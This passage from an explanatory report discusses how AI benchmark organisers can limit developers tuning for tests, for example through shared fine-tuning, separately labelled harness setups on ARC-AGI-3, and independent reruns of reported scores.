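They proved that if this condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, the competition has no stable outcome, because somebody can always gain by tuning a little more, and a rival then has reason to respond. If the condition holds for every pair, there is a stable outcome in which nobody tunes for the test and the models rank in order of real ability.

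Giving every model the same practice makes it harder for one to overtake another, because each additional training step helps less than the one before. Chen and colleagues measured this with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on WinoGrande. Without shared practice, one model needed only 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples at eight per step, to pass the next. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing the ranking required at least 384,668 more, or about 3 million examples.

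The experiment stopped at 3,000 steps, and the researchers estimated the larger figure by extending the fitted curves to more than a hundred times that length. The true number could be very different, but the curves flatten early enough to support the general conclusion. Chen and colleagues also assume that scores contain no random error and that developers know each other's abilities. They describe the method as useful but imperfect.

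The result depends on the practice material as well. Wang and Heckel trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source. An organiser who chose the material could therefore favour some entrants without meaning to. In their alternative, the model learns the format from a single solved example, then practises on the test questions without seeing the official answers, treating the answer it gives most often as correct. Scores then varied by less than 1% depending on the example. Models did about as well on questions left out of the practice as on those included, so they did not seem to be simply adapting to particular questions.

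Neither kind of practice would make a model forget test answers it had already memorised. The organiser also has to be able to train the models, and companies that keep their models private may not allow this. Someone who plans to use a chatbot without further training may care more about its score without practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method mainly for people who plan to adapt a model to a particular task.

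### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Before testing a model, an organiser has to decide how much surrounding software to allow. In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the official setup for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a version of the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

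When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it in two setups. In the standard setup, every model has the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup lets a model use the memory features its provider designed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The setup affected scores more than reasoning time did, since even the lowest adapted score was 96.7%.

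OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, advertised the 99.9%. ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, with clear labels.

Publishing two scores makes sense because the standard score compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is closer to what a customer can get from the product. Labeling results this way is more useful than the dagger on the New York Times bestseller list, because readers can see how much difference the setup made. However, the overview table in ARC Prize's *Results* has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, so readers there see only the 100.00% for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's November 2026 model.

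The two setups cover only some kinds of entries, since an entry may also include other tools or several models working together. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run its own programs. The model built maze solvers and other small tools for each game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had no such help. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also lists systems built for its Kaggle contests in a separate category.

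A service that sends each question to the most suitable of several models raises the same difficulty. It may be the better product, but its score does not show that any one of its models is better than a rival's. Banning such services would exclude products that people use, so it would be fairer to put them in a separate category or have companies list the parts. An organiser could check that list only if the company let it inspect the service or run the parts separately.

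### Reruns and audits

An organiser who runs the tests does not have to rely on the scores companies report. This would close the gap that MTEB left by accepting scores from entrants, and it also helps with honest mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 announcement after publishing it. One was a rival's result on FrontierMath, which OpenAI lowered from 87.8% to 78%.

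Reruns resemble chart compilers' audits, but they can settle questions that an audit cannot. A compiler who doubts a week's sales can study the records, remove what looks false and estimate what honest buyers did, but cannot repeat the week without the rigging. A benchmark organiser can give the same model the same test under the same conditions, or change one condition at a time to see what produced the score. When ARC Prize changed only the setup, GPT-6 Astra's score at the highest reasoning effort rose from 62.7% to 98.6%.

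An organiser needs fresh questions to expose a model that has memorised a test, because the model will get the old questions right again. A chart compiler who suspects rigging has no equivalent check, because next week's sales reflect next week's demand, which the false chart position may already have changed.

Reruns can be expensive. Testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in both setups, at six levels of reasoning effort, cost about $359,000 in total. An organiser with less money could rerun only the entries near the top and those that have risen unusually fast.
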